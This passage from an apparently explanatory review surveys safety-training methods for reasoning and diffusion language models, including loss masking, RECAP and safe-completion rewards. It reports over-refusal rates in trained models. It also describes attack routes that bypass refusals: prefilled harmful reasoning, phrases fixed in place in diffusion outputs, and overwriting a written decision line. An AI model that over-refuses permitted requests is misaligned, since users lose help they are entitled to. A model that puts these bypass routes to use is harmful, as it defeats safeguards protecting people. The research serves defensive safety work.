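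Other teams have found smaller benefits. Yang and colleagues repeated the method on the same Llama model and again found few harmful answers on StrongREJECT (2.6%), but the model refused 74.8% of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with 5.2% before training. Supplying the phrase without training raised that rate to only 22.4%. The training data may explain the difference, because Jeung and colleagues paired harmful requests with mathematics, so a model could fit the data by opening with the phrase whenever a request isn't a maths problem. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a similar problem in models trained without harmless examples, where over-refusal reached 54.7%.

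*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest comparison of loss masks. It also reports that unsafe answers often follow reasoning that has already identified the harm. This was true of 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's unsafe answers to a set of disguised requests. Across the five models examined, the most common pattern was reasoning that a warning would make the answer acceptable.

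One of their remedies keeps the model's flawed reasoning, then adds a passage that checks it and a safe answer. The loss covers only the check and the answer, as in a recovery example. They also trained Qwen3-8B on the same examples without masking the flawed reasoning, which is the comparison missing from work on ordinary recovery examples.

| Attack success | Before training | Loss on everything | Flawed reasoning masked |
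|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry-Bench | 45.5% | 23.6% | 16.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 13.6% | 5.4% | 1.5% |
| WildJailbreak | 38.8% | 22.4% | 8.0% |
| Rewritten requests (PAIR) | 81.7% | 59.8% | 26.8% |

The mask helped on all four tests. The original model wrote the flawed reasoning and should already predict it well, so the gradients from it were probably small, but training on it still made results worse. Some of the difference may come from weighting. If 400 tokens of flawed reasoning come before 60 tokens of checking and refusing, removing the mask cuts the share of the loss weight on those 60 tokens from 100% to 13% under token averaging. A run without the mask but with extra weight on the 60 tokens would separate the two effects.

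The supervised method in *STAR-S* (2026) uses the same kind of mask on flawed reasoning. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) instead trains the model to decide whether to refuse before it starts reasoning. A small classifier learns which requests a safe model refuses, and its predictions then provide the training signal for an extra output attached to the reasoning model. This fits the finding that much of the outcome is already predictable at the end of the prompt.

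### Correcting reasoning the model did not write

If the start of the reasoning has so much influence, a bad start should be hard to recover from. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* by making models continue the first 200 words of another model's reasoning. The share of safe answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 72% to 35% when it continued reasoning from the least safe model in its family. A 7-billion-parameter model's share rose from 36% to 64% when it continued the 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning.

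Their training method, RECAP, inserts misleading reasoning into half of the safety examples. Harmful requests get reasoning that leads towards compliance, and harmless ones get reasoning that leads towards refusal. The model has to continue from there, and a reward model scores only its final answer. Leaving out a limit on large updates, the learning signal for a group of *G* attempts at the same request is proportional to

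$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i\sum_{t>\ell}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid x,o_{i,<t}),\qquad \hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

Here *oᵢ* is the output of attempt *i*, *Rᵢ* is its reward and ℓ is the length of the inserted text. The inserted tokens get no training signal, but every later token does, including the model's own reasoning, even though the reward depends only on the answer. If one of four attempts recovers and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, training makes each later token of the successful attempt more likely, with a strength of 1.73, and each later token of the others less likely, with a strength of 0.58.

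RECAP thus adds the bad beginnings that ordinary reinforcement learning lacks. The model still has to recover occasionally to learn from them, because RECAP discards any group in which every attempt fails.

The next table compares, on a distilled Llama model, RECAP with two methods that used the same requests. The first three rows show safe answers, and the last row shows helpful answers to harmless requests.

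| Test | Original model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 57.8% | 73.5% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| StrongREJECT, harmful reasoning inserted | 45.1% | 57.5% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 24.4% | 71.6% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| XSTest | 90.4% | 80.0% | 78.0% | 91.9% |

Much of the advantage on XSTest probably comes from inserting overcautious reasoning into harmless requests, which trains the model to overrule unnecessary refusals as well as harmful plans. In a separate ablation, the team inserted text only into harmful requests, and helpfulness fell as they did so more often. When they inserted it into every harmful request, safety fell too, because the model no longer learned to start reasoning safely on its own.

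The researchers also tested RECAP by replacing the entire reasoning trace with harmful text, so that the model could only write the answer. The model gave safe answers 98.1% of the time, compared with 70.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. A reasoning model can therefore still refuse at the start of its answer, even if its reasoning has gone wrong.

A safe answer can follow unsafe reasoning, which matters if users can read the trace. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how often one is safe and the other is not. On StrongREJECT, the rate was 23.6% for a distilled Llama model and 0% for GPT-OSS-20B. In a Gemma model, prefilling the reasoning raised the rate from 5.8% to 37.4%. They call this mismatch deceptive alignment, but the measure detects inconsistency, not an intention to deceive.

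They blame rewards that score only the answer, and propose scoring the reasoning too. That explanation doesn't directly fit their evidence from the distilled Llama model, which learned by imitating complete outputs from DeepSeek-R1 without reinforcement learning of its own, though it may have inherited the habit from its teacher. Ri and colleagues found that existing safety methods mostly shifted models towards over-refusal without adding much real deliberation, so rewarding the reasoning could teach a model to write safer-sounding reasoning that has little effect on its answer.

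### An explicit decision between assessment and answer

The model in *ShallowDefend* assesses the user's intent, writes a decision such as "comply" or "refuse", and then replies. The earlier KL measurements showed that training changes its predictions most around the decision. The change is still concentrated in the text that determines the outcome, although it looks less shallow than an ordinary refusal by the usual test of the first few tokens.

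The simplest version of the training gives a reward of 1 if the decision matches the conversation's known label and the model writes a reply, and 0 otherwise. By default, every token of the final turn receives the learning signal. A variant masks the reply, so only the assessment and decision receive it. Because the reply follows from the decision, the model trained with masking still learned to refuse. It was somewhat more robust than the default but refused harmless requests more often.

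Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct originally gave safe replies an average of 59.9% of the time across five sets of harmful conversations. The new format alone raised this to 66.3%, and training raised it to 90.4%. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 10.0% to 20.4%. Removing the decision line did the most damage of any ablation, leaving the model less safe than the original against attacks written by people. Removing the assessment reduced safety much less and mainly made the model refuse more harmless requests. The assessment seems to help the model choose correctly, and the written decision seems to make the reply follow that choice.

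The tests in *ShallowDefend* suggest that moving the decision mostly relocates the single point of attack that a refusal opening creates, although the paper argues that the move eliminates it. Overwriting the decision could make replies either safer or less safe, and forcing a decision to refuse produced a safe reply every time, even before training. Anyone running the model's weights can write the decision line themselves, as they can with refusal tokens.

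### Diffusion models separate position from order

A diffusion language model starts with every token of the answer hidden. At each step it predicts all the hidden tokens at once, keeps some of the predictions and leaves the rest hidden for the next step, so it might fill in the fortieth word before the first. Attention runs in both directions, so a word near the end of the answer can influence the model's predictions for the words before it. An "early" token can therefore be one near the start of the text or one filled in during the first steps.

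In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured both step and position in two models, LLaDA and Dream. When the aligned versions faced harmful requests, "sorry" and "can't" were most often the leading predictions within the first 8% of steps and the first 2% to 8% of positions. So refusal words normally appear both early in the generation process and near the start of the response.

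To separate them, the team fixed a short phrase in a 128-token answer before the first step and varied the phrase's position. The table shows attack success on StrongREJECT.

| Model and phrase | No phrase | At the start | A quarter in | Halfway | Three quarters in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned LLaDA, agreeable phrase | 1.3% | 93.9% | 51.1% | 38.3% | 29.7% |
| Aligned Dream, agreeable phrase | 1.9% | 74.1% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
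| Base LLaDA, refusal phrase | 86.3% | 7.7% | 35.1% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| Base Dream, refusal phrase | 66.5% | 10.9% | 35.8% | 48.6% | 60.4% |

Words at the end of an answer can affect whether the whole answer is safe, which couldn't happen in a model that writes from left to right. But the start of the text still matters most. Wang and colleagues conclude that early commitments have a substantial effect wherever they appear. This holds for LLaDA but is too strong for Dream, where placing the agreeable phrase in the second half of the answer added only about ten harmful answers out of 313.

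In another experiment, the researchers varied the step at which they intervened, fixing a refusal word in place whenever it was the leading prediction. Intervening in the first few steps reduced harmful answers from the base models, but most of the benefit was gone after the eighth step. The result may exaggerate how quickly the sensitive period ends, because refusal words are the leading prediction mainly in early steps, so there would have been fewer chances to intervene later.

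The team also followed refusal words through the process. A signal for these words appeared in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, but the model fixed them in place in only 4.1%. In safe answers the figures were 100% and 98%, and the signal lasted nearly three times as long. How long a refusal signal persists therefore predicts the outcome much better than whether it appears at all. Wang and colleagues used this to reduce attack success without training, by fixing refusal words in place once their signal had persisted.

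A diffusion version of a recovery example would leave harmful words visible at scattered positions and train the model to fill in a safe answer around them. Extra weight on refusal words would probably matter most in examples where nearly everything is hidden, since these resemble the early steps of generation. Both suggestions are inferred from measurements of how the models generate text, which did not test training methods.

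### Rewarding the content of the whole answer

All these methods train models to choose between refusing and complying. OpenAI's safe-completion training, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, instead trains a model to judge how much help it can safely give. It begins with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning and answers. The examples include three kinds of response: a full answer, a limited answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives.

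Reinforcement learning then scores the final answer for helpfulness *h* and safety *s*, each from 0 to 1, and multiplies them:

$$r=h\times s$$

Suppose a full answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a curt refusal scores 0.2 and 1, and a general explanation scores 0.7 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.2 and 0.7. The opening words affect the reward only through what follows them, so an answer that starts with "Sure" can earn a high reward if the rest is safe, and one that starts with an apology can earn nothing if it goes on to give dangerous instructions.

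Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two models that otherwise had the same training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, safe-completion training made answers safer when the request could serve either good or bad purposes, and about as safe when it was openly malicious. The remaining failures were less severe, and the safe answers were more helpful. This is good evidence that a model need not either fully comply with or refuse every risky request.

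It is weaker evidence about shallow refusal. The models answered these prompts from the beginning, so the comparison doesn't show what they would do after a prefill. As in other reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs, few of the responses used in training begin harmfully. The models may also choose among the three kinds of response early in their reasoning, as the distilled models often do with refusal.

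Safe-completion training therefore avoids the problems caused by rewarding a refusal opening, but not those caused by contexts missing from training. It also makes the model's task harder later in the answer, where a general explanation can drift into dangerous detail at any sentence. Inserting misleading reasoning or harmful beginnings during reinforcement learning, as Peng and colleagues did, would give the model practice at stopping that drift.
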